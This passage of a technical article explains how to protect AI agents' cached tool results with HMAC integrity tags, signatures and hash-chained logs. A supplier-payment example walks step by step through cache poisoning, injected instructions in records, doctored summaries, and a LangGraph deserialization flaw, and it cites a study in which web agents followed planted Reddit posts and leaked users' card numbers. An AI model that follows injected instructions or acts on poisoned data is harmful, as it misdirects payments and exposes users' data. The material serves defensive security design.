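# Protecting AI Agents from Poisoned Tool-Result Caches: Integrity Tags, Signatures and Tamper-Evident Logs

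## Tool results, result caches and the cryptography used to protect them

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it call tools, such as searches, databases and file readers, and read what they return. Tools can be slow, and many charge by the call, so many agent systems store the results in a result cache and reuse them when the same request is repeated. Anyone who can write to the cache can change what the agent reads next without touching the tool or the model. Cryptographers developed most of the defences, including message authentication codes, digital signatures and tamper-evident logs, for networks and file stores long before AI agents existed. Most of the difficulty lies in applying them at the right points.

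### One step of an agent

A language model only reads and produces text. The program around it, called the runtime, executes tool calls and assembles the context, which is the text the model reads before its next step. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models describes this loop in *How tool use works*. The runtime sends the model a user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The runtime runs the tool, then sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added at the end. The model either requests another tool or gives its answer. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) reports that research and coding agents routinely repeat this loop 30 to 50 times or more in a session.

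For example, a company might use an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. An invoice arrives from supplier 4417, and the model proposes the call `get_supplier(id=4417)`. The runtime queries the supplier database, which returns a record with a bank account number ending in 0193. The runtime adds the record to the model's context, and the model proposes a payment to that account. The runtime also saves the record for 3,600 seconds in Redis, an in-memory database accessed over the network. Several of the company's other services use the same Redis installation. Twenty minutes later, a second invoice arrives from supplier 4417. The model proposes the same call, and this time the runtime reads the record from Redis instead of querying the supplier database.

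The model cannot tell these two occasions apart, because it receives a description of the tool and the result but nothing about how the runtime obtained the result. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that the result of an ordinary tool consists of an identifier that matches it to the request, the content and an optional error flag. A developer could add a line to the content stating where it came from and when, but that line would be more text from the same store, and the model could not check it.

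Any check therefore has to happen in the runtime, before the result enters the context. *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, likewise states that the client, which is the agent's side of the connection, should validate tool results before passing them to the model. The validation it describes covers only format. If a tool has published a schema for its output, the client should confirm that the result fits it. A supplier record with the wrong account number can still fit the schema, so this check would not detect the error.

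Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers. It normally passes their output to the model before the developer's application sees any of it, so a cache in that application is not involved. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that the application runs itself.

### Why systems store tool results

Agents repeat themselves. Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCaching*, examined a dataset of film-recommendation questions and found that over 40% of the tool calls repeated an earlier one. They give the example of a user who asks for the top five films and then for the top five science-fiction films. Some titles appear on both lists, and the model looks up their details twice. Each lookup takes time and many cost money, as the paper's typical figures show:

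| Tool | Time per call | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 700–2,000 ms | about $5.00 |
| Wikipedia fetch | 200–1,000 ms | free |
| Map planning | 50–1,000 ms | $5.00 |
| Weather query | about 200 ms | $1.60 |

At those rates, fifty searches run one after another take between 35 and 100 seconds and cost about 25 cents. A single user might accept that, but a service running thousands of sessions an hour has good reason to avoid it. When Zhai and colleagues added their cache to an existing tool-calling framework and made it large enough to store every call, the time to answer a film question fell from 16.2 to 10.7 seconds. On a set of factual questions that also needed some arithmetic, it fell from 15.9 to 12.2 seconds. The cache answered 51% of the calls for the film questions and 29% for the factual ones.

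The 40% can't be taken as a rate for agents in general, because each film question compares four candidates with four reference films, so popular titles are likely to recur. Zhai and colleagues also note the lack of public datasets that reflect real tool-calling workloads. *CARE-PO* (2026), a paper on wasteful tool calls, reports a lower figure from another setting. Of 7,964 agent calls that a diagnostic judge had labelled, a fixed rule flagged 1,307, about 16%, as near-duplicates. The judge classed 96.9% of those as blind retries. A cache reduces the work needed for a blind retry but doesn't make the retry more useful, and a cache that requires an exact match will miss retries in which the model has changed a word.

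Agents can repeat tool calls much more often when many copies attempt the same task. Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TVCACHE* during training, where a model makes several parallel attempts at each problem. Tool calls took up between 7% and 43% of the time on average, depending on the workload. A cache answered up to 70% of the calls and cut the median time per call by a factor of up to 6.9. A deployed agent serving unrelated users will see less overlap, but *Cortex* (2025) reports that requests in search and coding tasks also concentrate on a small set of popular items, which are reused in bursts.

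Reusing a cached result can also cause errors without any attacker. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again. A cache that matches calls only by tool name and arguments returns the old text the second time. Designers therefore limit what they cache and for how long. Zhai and colleagues divide calls into requests for information, which may be cached, and commands such as sending a message, which never are. They suggest lifetimes of 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 for computed results and 3,600 for static knowledge, and they do not cache anything with a lifetime of 60 seconds or less. A caching library for MCP servers also keeps tool results for one hour by default (docs.rs, *fastmcp_server/caching.rs*), and developers can change this for each tool.

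By these rules, the result of `get_supplier` can stay in the cache for an hour because it is information that seldom changes. The payment is a command, so it is never cached and runs afresh every time. This is sensible, since it prevents the runtime from reporting an old payment as a new one. But it doesn't protect against a poisoned entry, meaning a cache entry that an attacker wrote, altered or caused the runtime to serve for the wrong request. The payment command takes its account number from the cached supplier record, so a poisoned record can give it the wrong account.

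### Where the cache sits

The simplest cache is held in the memory of a single process and disappears when the process stops. This is the default in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. FastMCP's *storage backends* page recommends files on disk for a single server that has to keep its cache through a restart, and Redis for several servers sharing one cache. The proxy documented in docs.rs' *Module cache* can hold tool results in memory, in Redis or in SQLite, a small database that keeps everything in one file.

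Each move away from process memory adds people and programs that can reach the data. An attacker generally needs control of the process to alter an entry in memory, but may need only a password or a file permission to alter one in Redis or in a file. NIST's *CVE-2026-27794 Detail*, the US vulnerability database's entry on a flaw in the caching layer of the agent framework LangGraph, lists weakly protected Redis servers, cache infrastructure shared with other services and writable SQLite files among the ways an attacker could get to the cache.

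A proxy, or gateway, also increases the risk because it stands between many agents and many tools, so one stored response can reach all of those agents. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) specification, a server attaches two hints to certain responses: how long the client may treat the response as fresh, and whether it is "public" or "private". Any shared gateway may store a public response and serve it to any user. The hints apply to lists of tools and prompts and to reads of resources such as files, but not to tool calls. Developers who want to cache tool calls rely on separate software with its own rules, such as FastMCP's caching component, which stores the results and returns the stored copy when a later call matches, without running the tool again.

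The data these stores keep with each result is mostly for managing the cache. In the toolkit described in TanStack's *Built-in Middleware*, an entry consists of the result and a timestamp. Zhai and colleagues record more, including the size of the result, the number of times the cache has served it and a score for its value, to decide which entries to keep. None of these fields would show that someone had changed the account number.

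Some systems cache what a model produces from data as well as the data itself. *SemanticALLI* (Chillara, Kline and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketing-analytics product that stores intermediate steps between a user's question and the finished dashboard. At the stage that produces charts, the cache answered 4,023 of 4,841 requests, with a median time of 2.66 milliseconds. An altered entry at such a stage carries its error into every later step that uses it. The system cannot fetch the original again, because it came from a model rather than a tool.

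Prompt caching is different from result caching. Lumer and colleagues explain that in prompt caching, the model's provider keeps the internal computations for the opening part of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. This reduced costs by 41% to 80% in their tests. The runtime still decides what text to send, and a result cache supplies part of that text, so the result cache needs protection even if the provider's systems are perfectly secure.

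### A cache feeds the agent, a log records what it did

Agent systems usually also keep a log, which can look much like the cache. Under the MCP specification, clients should log tool usage for audit purposes as well as validate tool results, and the log may well contain the same supplier records, with the same timestamps, as the cache. The runtime reads the cache within milliseconds to build the context, while people and monitoring software read the log, perhaps weeks later, to find out what happened.

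If an attacker changes 0193 to 7720 in the cache, the agent pays the wrong account. Changing the log doesn't affect the agent's behavior, but it misleads investigators about what the agent did. A careful attacker would want to change both. The cache entry expires within the hour, and the next call replaces it with the genuine record from the supplier database. The bank can still show that money went to an account ending in 7720, but only the log can show that the agent read that number in a tool result and did not invent it.

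The runtime needs to log every tool result it passes to the model, including results from the cache. The supplier database's access log is a poor substitute because the tool does not run on a cache hit, so the database records the first call but not a repeat call answered from the cache. The runtime's log also needs protection against tampering, usually a hash chain, in which each record includes a hash of the one before.

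### Hashes, integrity tags and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Anyone can compute it without a secret, and changing a single digit of the data gives a completely different hash. Result caches already use hashes to identify requests. A cache files each result under a cache key, which Zhai and colleagues make by hashing the tool's name together with its arguments. LangGraph likewise hashes the input of each step by default, according to LangChain's *Node-level caching in LangGraph*. These hashes don't cover the stored result, so an attacker can change the stored answer to `get_supplier(id=4417)` without changing its cache key, and the next lookup will return the altered record.

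Suppose the developer also stores a hash of the record. Redis then holds the pair *(r, H(r))*, where *r* is the genuine record and *H(r)* is its hash, and on every read the runtime recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. This will catch a failing disk or an interrupted write, but it will not stop an attacker with write access. The attacker can create a record *r′* that has the account ending 7720, compute *H(r′)* with the same public function, and overwrite the stored pair with *(r′, H(r′))*. The runtime will then pass the false record to the model, because the comparison only checks that the two stored values agree with each other. The hash would be useful if the runtime kept it somewhere the attacker could not write, though for a record this small the runtime might as well keep the record there too.

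An integrity tag closes this gap by using a secret key. Its technical name is a message authentication code, or MAC, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a checksum that uses a symmetric key to detect both accidental and intentional changes. "Symmetric" means that the same key is used to make the tag and to check it. The writer runs the algorithm on the key and the data and attaches the short value it produces, as MITRE's *Message Authentication* explains. The reader repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* page lists three approved general-purpose algorithms, HMAC, KMAC and CMAC. HMAC, which is built from an ordinary hash function, is the usual choice. Redis now holds *(r, T(K, r))*, where *K* is the key and *T* the tagging algorithm. An attacker can still overwrite the record, but cannot compute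 a tag for the new one without *K*. This protection works only if *K* is kept out of Redis and away from the other services that use Redis.

A valid tag shows that someone who holds the key produced it for exactly this data. Only key holders can verify the tag, and any of them could have made it, so it does not identify which one did. If the payments runtime and a reporting service share *K*, an auditor cannot tell from the tag which of them wrote a given record. In NIST's terms, a MAC does not provide non-repudiation, the property that the maker of a record cannot later deny having made it.

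A digital signature lets others verify a record without giving them the ability to forge one. The signer has two related keys and signs with the private key, which the signer never shares. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a successful check establishes that the data is intact and where it came from. If the supplier database signed its records, the runtime, the auditor and the bank could each verify that the account ending 0193 came from the database, but none of them could create a record that passed the same check. Neither a signature nor a tag hides the data, so anyone who can read the Redis store can still read the account number.

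For the payments agent, the choice depends on who needs to trust the cache entry. An integrity tag is enough if the same runtime writes the entry and reads it back twenty minutes later. If a second company's agent relies on the entry, or an auditor has to determine months later whether the database or the runtime supplied the wrong number, a tag made with a shared key is insufficient.

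## Who can write to a result cache, and what a doctored entry does

An integrity tag protects only against writers who lack the key, so a developer needs to know who can write to the cache before deciding who should hold the key. The cache usually has more writers than the design suggests. The payments company's Redis installation serves several programs besides the agent, and any program that can log in may also be able to change a supplier's cached bank account number.

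### Finding the writers

The developer starts by listing every store that holds a tool result between the tool and the model's context. The result cache is the obvious one, but a gateway may keep another. Agent frameworks also save checkpoints, which are copies of a session's state that let an agent resume after an interruption. A checkpoint contains tool results the agent has already read, and the runtime puts them back into the context when the session resumes. The list also includes stored summaries of earlier results, and the snapshots and backups that administrators use to restore any of these stores.

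For each store, the developer then lists everyone and everything that can change its contents:

- services that connect to it, including those that have nothing to do with the agent
- other tenants, if a hosting company or gateway serves several customers from one store
- people with administrative access
- accounts with permission to write the file, if the store is a file
- anyone who can read a credential for the store

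Developers easily overlook people who can gain write access to a cache by reading its password. The company that maintains the Redis database recommends giving each client a named user with limited permissions. An older method uses a single password for all clients. The administrator writes it in clear text in the server's configuration file, and each client keeps a copy in its own configuration, so anyone who can read one of those files can write to the cache. Clients also send the password unencrypted unless the administrator has turned on TLS, so someone listening on the network could read it. If nobody has set up authentication, the default user needs no password and can run every command on every entry. The server then accepts connections only from programs on its own machine, but an administrator can turn that restriction off.

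A tool could also insert crafted records into a result cache if it runs inside the runtime's process or can read the runtime's configuration files. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools for agents, includes one that inserts such records into the agent's memory or knowledge base.

Suppose the payments company keeps three things in Redis: cached supplier records, short summaries of each supplier's file, and checkpoints of unfinished agent sessions. A reporting service and a website where suppliers look up their invoices use the same installation, and every program logs in with the same password. The search for writers gives this result:

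| Store | Who can write | Means of access | Needs to write supplier data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | Payments runtime | Shared password | Yes |
| Redis | Reporting service | Shared password | No, it only reads |
| Redis | Supplier website | Shared password | No, it stores only its own login sessions |
| Redis | Engineers and the deployment system | Configuration files containing the password | No |
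| Redis snapshot file | Administrators of the Redis machine, backup software | File permissions | Only to restore a backup |
| Runtime's memory | Any tool that runs inside the runtime | Same process | No |

In normal operation, only the payments runtime needs to write to the cache. Of the other components that can, the supplier website is the most worrying because outsiders use it. A flaw in one of its forms could give a stranger write access to the data the agent relies on, and the website's developers probably never thought of it as part of the payment system.

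The company can shorten the list without cryptography. Redis' *ACL SETUSER* describes how an administrator can limit a user to entries whose names match a pattern and, since version 7.0, let the user read those entries without writing to them. The reporting service could then read supplier records but not change them, and the website could lose access to them. The company can check what the server allows with `ACL LIST`, which prints every user's permissions. The administrators, the backup software, the tools inside the runtime and anyone who obtained the runtime's password would remain on the list.

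Some software makes it easy to share credentials. According to its PyPI page, the *LangGraph Redis* package stores LangGraph data, including checkpoints, in Redis and also provides a tool-result cache. Developers can run the cache over the same connection as the checkpoints, and a single credential can then write to both.

### CVE-2026-27794 in LangGraph

Until early 2026, someone who could write to a LangGraph cache could sometimes run code inside the agent's runtime, as well as change text, because of a flaw in the caching layer (CVE-2026-27794). Peter Girnus, Demeng Chen and Brandon Niemczyk of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, in December 2025, according to the initiative's *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

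A cache such as Redis stores bytes, so a program has to convert its data to bytes when it writes and rebuild the data when it reads. LangGraph normally used a compact format called msgpack, and fell back on pickle, Python's own format, for objects msgpack could not handle. Pickle can rebuild almost any Python object because its data is in effect a list of steps for Python to carry out, and those steps can include running other code. LangGraph labeled these entries "pickle", and when it read any entry with that label, it passed the bytes to Python's pickle loader. LangGraph stored the label in the cache next to the data, so anyone who could write the data could also write the label.

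OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026), a copy of LangGraph's own advisory in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists three conditions, all of which had to hold:

1. The developer had enabled a cache, which LangGraph does not do by default.
2. The developer had opted at least one node, meaning one step of the agent's workflow, into caching.
3. The attacker could write to the store behind the cache.

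The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 6.6 out of 10, or medium, because the conditions for exploiting it are difficult to meet. The possible damage was severe, since code inside the runtime can use whatever credentials the runtime holds. If the company had been tagging its cache entries, the attacker could also have read the secret key and made valid tags for false records.

LangGraph's maintainers fixed the flaw by disabling the pickle fallback by default in version 4.0.0 of `langgraph-checkpoint`, the package that contains the caching layer.

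Two similar flaws became public later in the year. GCVE's advisory *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) concerns msgpack, which can also rebuild some Python objects. LangGraph responded by adding an optional strict mode that accepts only types on a built-in safe list and types the developer has approved. Without strict mode, LangGraph still accepts unlisted types and logs a warning. OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) describes a comparable problem with JSON, which the maintainers fixed in version 4.1.1. Both advisories concern checkpoints, but the cache used the same data-conversion component by default. LangChain's *jsonplus* page still warns that an attacker who can write directly to the checkpoint database may be able to trigger code execution.

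These fixes limit what kinds of object stored bytes can become, but none checks who wrote the bytes. A bank account number is a string of digits, and every format has to allow strings. "7720" is as acceptable as "0193", so a fully patched LangGraph with strict mode on would load the altered supplier record without an error and pass it to the model.

In much ordinary software, a wrong cached value causes a wrong figure on a screen, which is far less serious than code execution. The difference is smaller for an agent because the model uses the text it reads to decide which commands to propose, so an attacker who can change only that text may still be able to trigger a payment.

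### From a changed entry to a payment

Suppose the runtime caches the genuine record for supplier 4417 at 10:00, to expire at 11:00. At 10:05, an attacker who has broken into the supplier website uses the shared password to replace the account number ending in 0193 with one ending in 7720, leaving the supplier's name, address and tax number unchanged. The attacker can find the entry by computing its cache key, which requires no secret, or by using the shared password to search the entries.

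The attacker can also change how long the entry lasts. Redis keeps an expiry time for each entry, and a standard command removes it. The LangGraph package on PyPI uses this command to let developers keep chosen checkpoints indefinitely. An attacker with permission to run it could do the same with a false supplier record, so the one-hour limit isn't a reliable security measure. According to LangChain's *CachePolicy* page, an entry in the JavaScript version of LangGraph also never expires unless the developer sets a lifetime.

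At 10:20, the second invoice from supplier 4417 arrives and the model proposes `get_supplier(id=4417)`. The runtime computes the cache key, finds the entry and rebuilds the record. The false record passes the format check, and the runtime doesn't contact the supplier database, which still has the correct number.

The runtime then adds the record to the context exactly as it would add a fresh result. The model reads that supplier 4417 has an account ending in 7720 and proposes a payment to that account, which the runtime carries out immediately. Both the model and the payment tool have followed their instructions correctly.

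The false number stays in the context until the session ends, even if an administrator deletes the cache entry at 10:21. If the runtime saves a checkpoint, the number is in the checkpoint too. If the model updates its summary of the supplier's file, it may copy the number there, and a later reader would have no way to tell that it came from a poisoned entry.

### Changed facts, added instructions and doctored summaries

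The attacker in this example changed a fact, but could have used the same access to add an instruction to the record or rewrite the stored summary. Some of these changes are easier than others for a defender to notice from the text alone. MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems has an entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, that covers both false or misleading information and malicious instructions.

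A changed fact doesn't look suspicious, since the altered record still has an account number in the field where one belongs. Many companies scan tool results, often with a second model, for text that gives the agent orders, but this record contains none. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool results doesn't help either, because the model is still supposed to use the facts in them. Only a comparison with another source, such as the account the company paid last month, would reveal the change.

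An added instruction is a form of prompt injection, which is text in the data an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker might leave the account number alone and add a sentence to the record's notes field telling the agent to pay a different account without asking for confirmation. An added instruction can do more than a changed fact because it could also tell the agent to use other tools, for example to email the supplier list to someone. But it works only if the model follows it, and it is the only kind of doctored content that a filter for instructions has a reasonable chance of detecting. An attacker can reduce that chance by phrasing the instruction as information, for example by writing that the account ending in 7720 has replaced the old one.

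An attacker can do damage by deleting parts of a summary. Suppose the genuine summary for supplier 4417 includes the supplier's March warning about fraudsters sending invoices in its name, and an instruction for staff to confirm any change of bank details by telephone. The attacker deletes both. Everything left in the summary is true, but when an invoice with new bank details arrives, the agent has no reason to ask staff to confirm them by telephone.

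A filter that looks for instructions can't detect one that has been deleted. It might even flag only the genuine summary, which still contains the instruction. A distorted summary is no easier to catch. If the attacker replaced the warning with a statement that the supplier changed banks in March, the new sentence would read like any other item in the file. Running the tool again would not restore the original wording, so summaries need their own protection.

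Checking who wrote an entry avoids these difficulties because the check doesn't depend on the entry's content. If the attacker cannot make a valid tag, the altered number, the added instruction and the shortened summary all fail the check.

### Planting text where a tool will read it

Many attacks on agents don't involve the cache at all. The attacker puts text on a web page, in a document or in an email, and waits for a tool to retrieve it. The two attackers can end up with the same words in the model's context, but they differ in several ways:

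| | Attacker who writes to the cache | Attacker who plants text at a source |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A credential, a file permission or control of a service that has one | An account on a website, or the ability to send a document |
| Persistence | Until the entry expires, or longer if the attacker changes its lifetime | Until someone removes the text, plus the lifetime of any cached copies |
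| Sessions reached | Those that share the cache and look up the same entry | Any session, at any company, whose tools retrieve the text |
| Visible at the source | No | Yes |

Planting text needs much less access. In early 2025, Li, Zhou and colleagues wrote Reddit posts that sent web agents to a site they had built for a fictitious refrigerator (*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, 2025). Agents that arrived through Reddit gave away information such as credit card numbers and addresses in all 10 trials. When the researchers gave an agent the site's URL directly, the attack failed in all 10. These agents are long out of date, so the success rate is weak evidence about current models. The contrast is still relevant, because the agents were more likely to act when they came from a source they trusted.

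Someone who can write to the cache can change data that the agent trusts more than outside documents. A careful company will design its agent to treat invoices with suspicion, because suppliers can put whatever they like in them. But the agent has good reason to rely on the bank account field in the company's own database, which suppliers cannot edit. An attacker with access to the cache can change the cached copy of that field, or any other part of any cached result.

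*MemMorph* (2026), which studies agents' long-term memory, similarly distinguishes an attacker who writes directly to the memory store from one who only talks to the agent as an ordinary user, hoping it will remember what they say. Neither attacker can change the tools, the model or its prompts. Attackers without write access can also poison some result caches by getting a stored result matched to the wrong request, as *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) demonstrates for caches that match requests by meaning.

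Planted text can last a long time if the agent has a memory. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, the attacker adds text to one tool result in one session and does nothing more. After each session *t*, the agent updates its memory as *M<sub>t</sub> = U(M<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>)*, where *τ<sub>t</sub>* is the record of the session, *M<sub>t−1</sub>* is the previous memory and *U* is the update procedure. Once the planted text gets into the memory, each later update starts from a memory that already contains it. A poisoned cache entry could carry over into later sessions in the same way, because the update procedure uses the session record whether a result came from the tool or the cache.

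The configuration determines how many sessions a poisoned entry reaches. TanStack's toolkit keeps the cache in memory by default, but a developer who moves it to shared storage such as Redis also shares it across chats. Under the Model Context Protocol, a gateway may share the result of a resource read marked "public" even if the server required a login. By default, however, the protocol's official Python software marks every response "private" with a lifetime of zero, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* page, although clients may ignore these hints. The protocol also lets clients serve an expired copy if they can't fetch a new one, so a poisoned copy could remain in use during an outage.

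The last row of the table matters most to investigators. If an attacker plants text on a website, the site's owner can find and delete it. But if the attacker changes the cache, the company's staff will query the supplier database, see the account ending in 0193 and find nothing wrong. If they rerun the agent after the entry has expired, it will behave correctly.

### Whether write access is already a serious compromise

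A common objection is that an attacker who can write to the cache has already broken into the system. LangGraph's maintainers made this point in the March advisory listed by GCVE, writing that in most deployments, the ability to change stored checkpoints "already implies a serious incident". On this view, the company should focus on keeping attackers out of the store, because anyone who gets in probably has easier ways to cause harm than editing a supplier record.

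The severity scores for CVE-2026-27794 reflect the same disagreement. LangGraph's advisory scores the flaw at 6.6, while the Zero Day Initiative scores it at 8.1. They differ only on the privileges an attacker needs beforehand, which the advisory rates as high and the Zero Day Initiative as none. The possible damage contributes about 5.9 points to both scores. Ease of exploitation adds about 0.7 if the attacker needs high privileges and about 2.2 if not. Either rating can be right, depending on the installation. An attacker needs no privileges to write to a Redis server that accepts connections from anywhere without a password, but may need an administrator's privileges to write to a well-managed database.

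The objection has some support, since there appears to be no publicly documented incident in which an attacker altered cached tool results to mislead an agent. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27794* (2026) entry shows that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation of the LangGraph flaw on the day it became public. In late September, a widely used forecasting model estimated about a 1% chance of exploitation within 30 days. *Context Poisoning via Shared Cache Abuse*, by the security company SOCRadar, describes almost exactly the attack in the supplier example, with false entries in a Redis cache misleading later tasks, but it presents this as a scenario and names no victim.

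The lack of known losses is weak evidence that nobody has tried altering a cache entry. An altered entry disappears when it expires, and a company that doesn't log cached results could easily blame a wrong payment on a model error. But without known losses to count, the argument for protecting caches rests on who has access to them.

An integrity tag would add almost nothing to a cache held in the runtime's own memory, because an attacker who can change that cache usually controls the runtime already. A tag is much more useful when several services share a cache, because a service with little authority can then influence an agent with far more. For example, a supplier website that cannot make payments can still choose where the agent's payments go if it has write access to the supplier records.

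Caches are also often less well guarded than the systems that rely on them. Redis designed its database for "trusted clients inside trusted environments", but it acknowledges that many users leave it exposed to the internet. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined the caches in widely used software for running language models and concluded that they often "emphasize speed while neglecting security". The paper adds that the danger grows when tenants share a cache, because unprivileged users can then influence what the cache returns to others. It covers caches of model computations and answers, not tool results, but developers have the same reasons to favor speed in both.

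Tool-result caches like the one in the supplier example are not unusual. The sample code in Redis' *Tool Result Caching* guide connects to Redis on the developer's machine without a password and stores a company-lookup tool's results there for an hour. This setup is normal for a demonstration but would be unsafe on a shared network.

The payments company can settle the question for its own system by comparing what each writer in its table can already do with what the agent can do. Engineers who can deploy code to the payments runtime could redirect payments without touching the cache, so protecting the cache does little to restrain them. The reporting service and the supplier website can move money only through the cache, so the company should deal with them first.

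## Tagging each cached result and checking the tag on every read

The payments company can stop the reporting service and the supplier website from redirecting payments by giving the payments runtime a secret key that neither of them has. The runtime attaches an integrity tag to every result it stores in Redis and checks the tag on every read. HMAC, the usual way to make such a tag, has held up well since the 1990s, and developers have mostly made their mistakes in the code around it. Latacora's *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019) reviews Amazon Web Services' (AWS) successive request-signing methods and concludes that none of their weaknesses lay in HMAC itself.

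### How HMAC makes a tag

HMAC runs an ordinary hash function twice and mixes in the secret key each time. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, defined the tag *t* for a key *K* and a message *M* as

*t = HMAC(K, M) = H((K<sub>0</sub> ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K<sub>0</sub> ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))*

Here *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The calculation has three steps:

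1. Add zeros to the key until it fills one block of the hash function's input, which is 64 bytes for the common hash function SHA-256. This gives *K<sub>0</sub>*.
2. Combine *K<sub>0</sub>* with *ipad*, a fixed byte repeated 64 times, put the outcome in front of the message, and hash the whole string.
3. Combine *K<sub>0</sub>* with *opad*, a different repeated byte, put that in front of the hash from step 2, and hash again.

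With SHA-256 the tag is 32 bytes long, however long the message is.

Hashing the key and message in a single pass, *H(K ‖ M)*, is unsafe with many hash functions, including SHA-256. These functions process their input block by block and output the state they reach at the end. An attacker who knows the output can continue from that state, add data to the end of the message and compute a valid tag for the longer message without knowing the key. Flickr's API used a single pass like this, according to Latacora. HMAC's second pass hides the state that the attacker would need.

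Developers should call a standard library for all this, and they can check its output against published test values. Krawczyk and colleagues give a test value for the older hash function MD5, in which the key `Jefe` and the message `what do ya want for nothing?` produce the tag `750c783e6ab0b503eaa86e310a5db738`. MD5 is suitable only for this test. The draft NIST standard *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024) approves only newer functions such as SHA-256, for which NIST publishes test values. NIST expects to issue the final version when it withdraws the current standard.

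### How long the tag should be

An attacker without the key can still guess. A tag of *n* bits has *2<sup>n</sup>* possible values, so the chance that at least one of *q* guesses succeeds is about *q/2<sup>n</sup>*:

| Tag length | Chance after 1 million guesses | Chance after 1 trillion guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1 in 4,295 | Certain |
| 64 bits | 1 in 18 trillion | 1 in 18 million |
| 128 bits | 1 in 3.4 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 1 in 3.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
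| 256 bits | 1 in 1.2 × 10<sup>71</sup> | 1 in 1.2 × 10<sup>65</sup> |

The attacker can test each of these guesses only by writing it to Redis and waiting for the runtime to read it. This slows the attack and leaves a record of failed checks.

Some systems keep only the first part of the tag to save space. Sönmez Turan and Brandão allow tags as short as 32 bits, but they require the developer to limit the number of failed checks and stop using the key at that limit. In their example, a system with 64-bit tags that tolerates a forgery probability of 2<sup>−40</sup> (about one in a trillion) has to retire the key after 2<sup>24</sup> failures (about 16.8 million). ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, is stricter. According to a guide by the security company Quarkslab, it advises against tags shorter than 96 bits and accepts 64 bits only if the system makes no more than 2<sup>20</sup> checks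 with one key, whether they succeed or fail. Short tags make sense on a smart card, but a supplier record in Redis has room for all 32 bytes, so the company has no reason to shorten the tag.

### What the tag has to cover

A tag over the supplier record alone would stop an attacker from changing 0193 to 7720, but it would not stop the attacker from moving a genuine record. Suppose the attacker is a real supplier, number 5120, whose account ends in 8852, and the runtime has cached and tagged the record for 5120. The attacker uses the shared Redis password to copy that entry, including its tag, over the entry for supplier 4417. The tag is still valid because the runtime made it for these bytes. When the next invoice from supplier 4417 arrives, the runtime reads the attacker's record and pays the attacker's account.

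The tag therefore has to cover the request that produced the result and the period for which the result is valid, as well as the result itself:

| Field | Value in the example | What an attacker could do if the tag left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Format name and version | `tool-cache/2` | Pass off data that the runtime tagged for another purpose, or under an older format with fewer protected fields |
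| Tenant | `payments` | Copy an entry from one customer of a shared service to another |
| Tool name | `get_supplier` | Present one tool's output as another's, such as a supplier's own application form as the approved record |
| Tool version | `3` | Bring back a result from before the company fixed an error in the tool |
| Hash of the arguments | Hash of `{"id":4417}` | Copy supplier 5120's record into supplier 4417's entry |
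| Result | The supplier record | Change 0193 to 7720 |
| Creation time | 10:00 | Make an old result look new to a tool that accepts only recent ones |
| Expiry time | 11:00 | Keep an old record in use indefinitely |

The tagged data needs its own expiry time because an attacker may be able to remove the one in Redis.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol has rules for a closely related problem. A server sometimes needs to ask the user a question in the middle of a tool call. Under *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server ends the call early and returns its question with a string called `requestState`, which records its progress. The client asks the user, then repeats the call with the answer and the string. The server doesn't have to store anything between the two calls, but the client could edit the string before sending it back.

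*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a tool that asks for confirmation before it deletes three files. If nothing protects the string, a malicious client can change "step 1" to "step 2" and substitute a different file. The server then deletes that file as if the user had already agreed. The sample in the Model Context Protocol's (2026) release candidate announcement had no such protection. Its string is in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and decodes to `{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`. The sample in the final specification has an encrypted and tagged string instead.

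The final rules require servers to treat `requestState` as attacker-controlled data. If the string can influence authorization, access to resources or business logic, the server must protect its integrity, for example with HMAC, and reject any string that fails the check. A server may skip this protection only if tampering could cause nothing worse than a failed request. The Model Context Protocol also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and an identifier for the original request in the protected data, and checking all three when the string comes back. This identifier can be the method name with a hash of the important arguments, similar to the tool name and argument hash in the table.

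These rules don't apply to result caches, but their exception for harmless tampering is a useful test for cached tool results. Almost none would qualify, because a false result doesn't make the request fail, and the model continues with the false data.

### Turning the fields into bytes

HMAC takes a single string of bytes, so the runtime has to join the fields together first. Simply writing one after another is unsafe. Suppose the developer joins the tool name, the tool version and the supplier number. These two inputs are different:

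- `get_supplier`, version `1`, supplier `14417`
- `get_supplier`, version `11`, supplier `4417`

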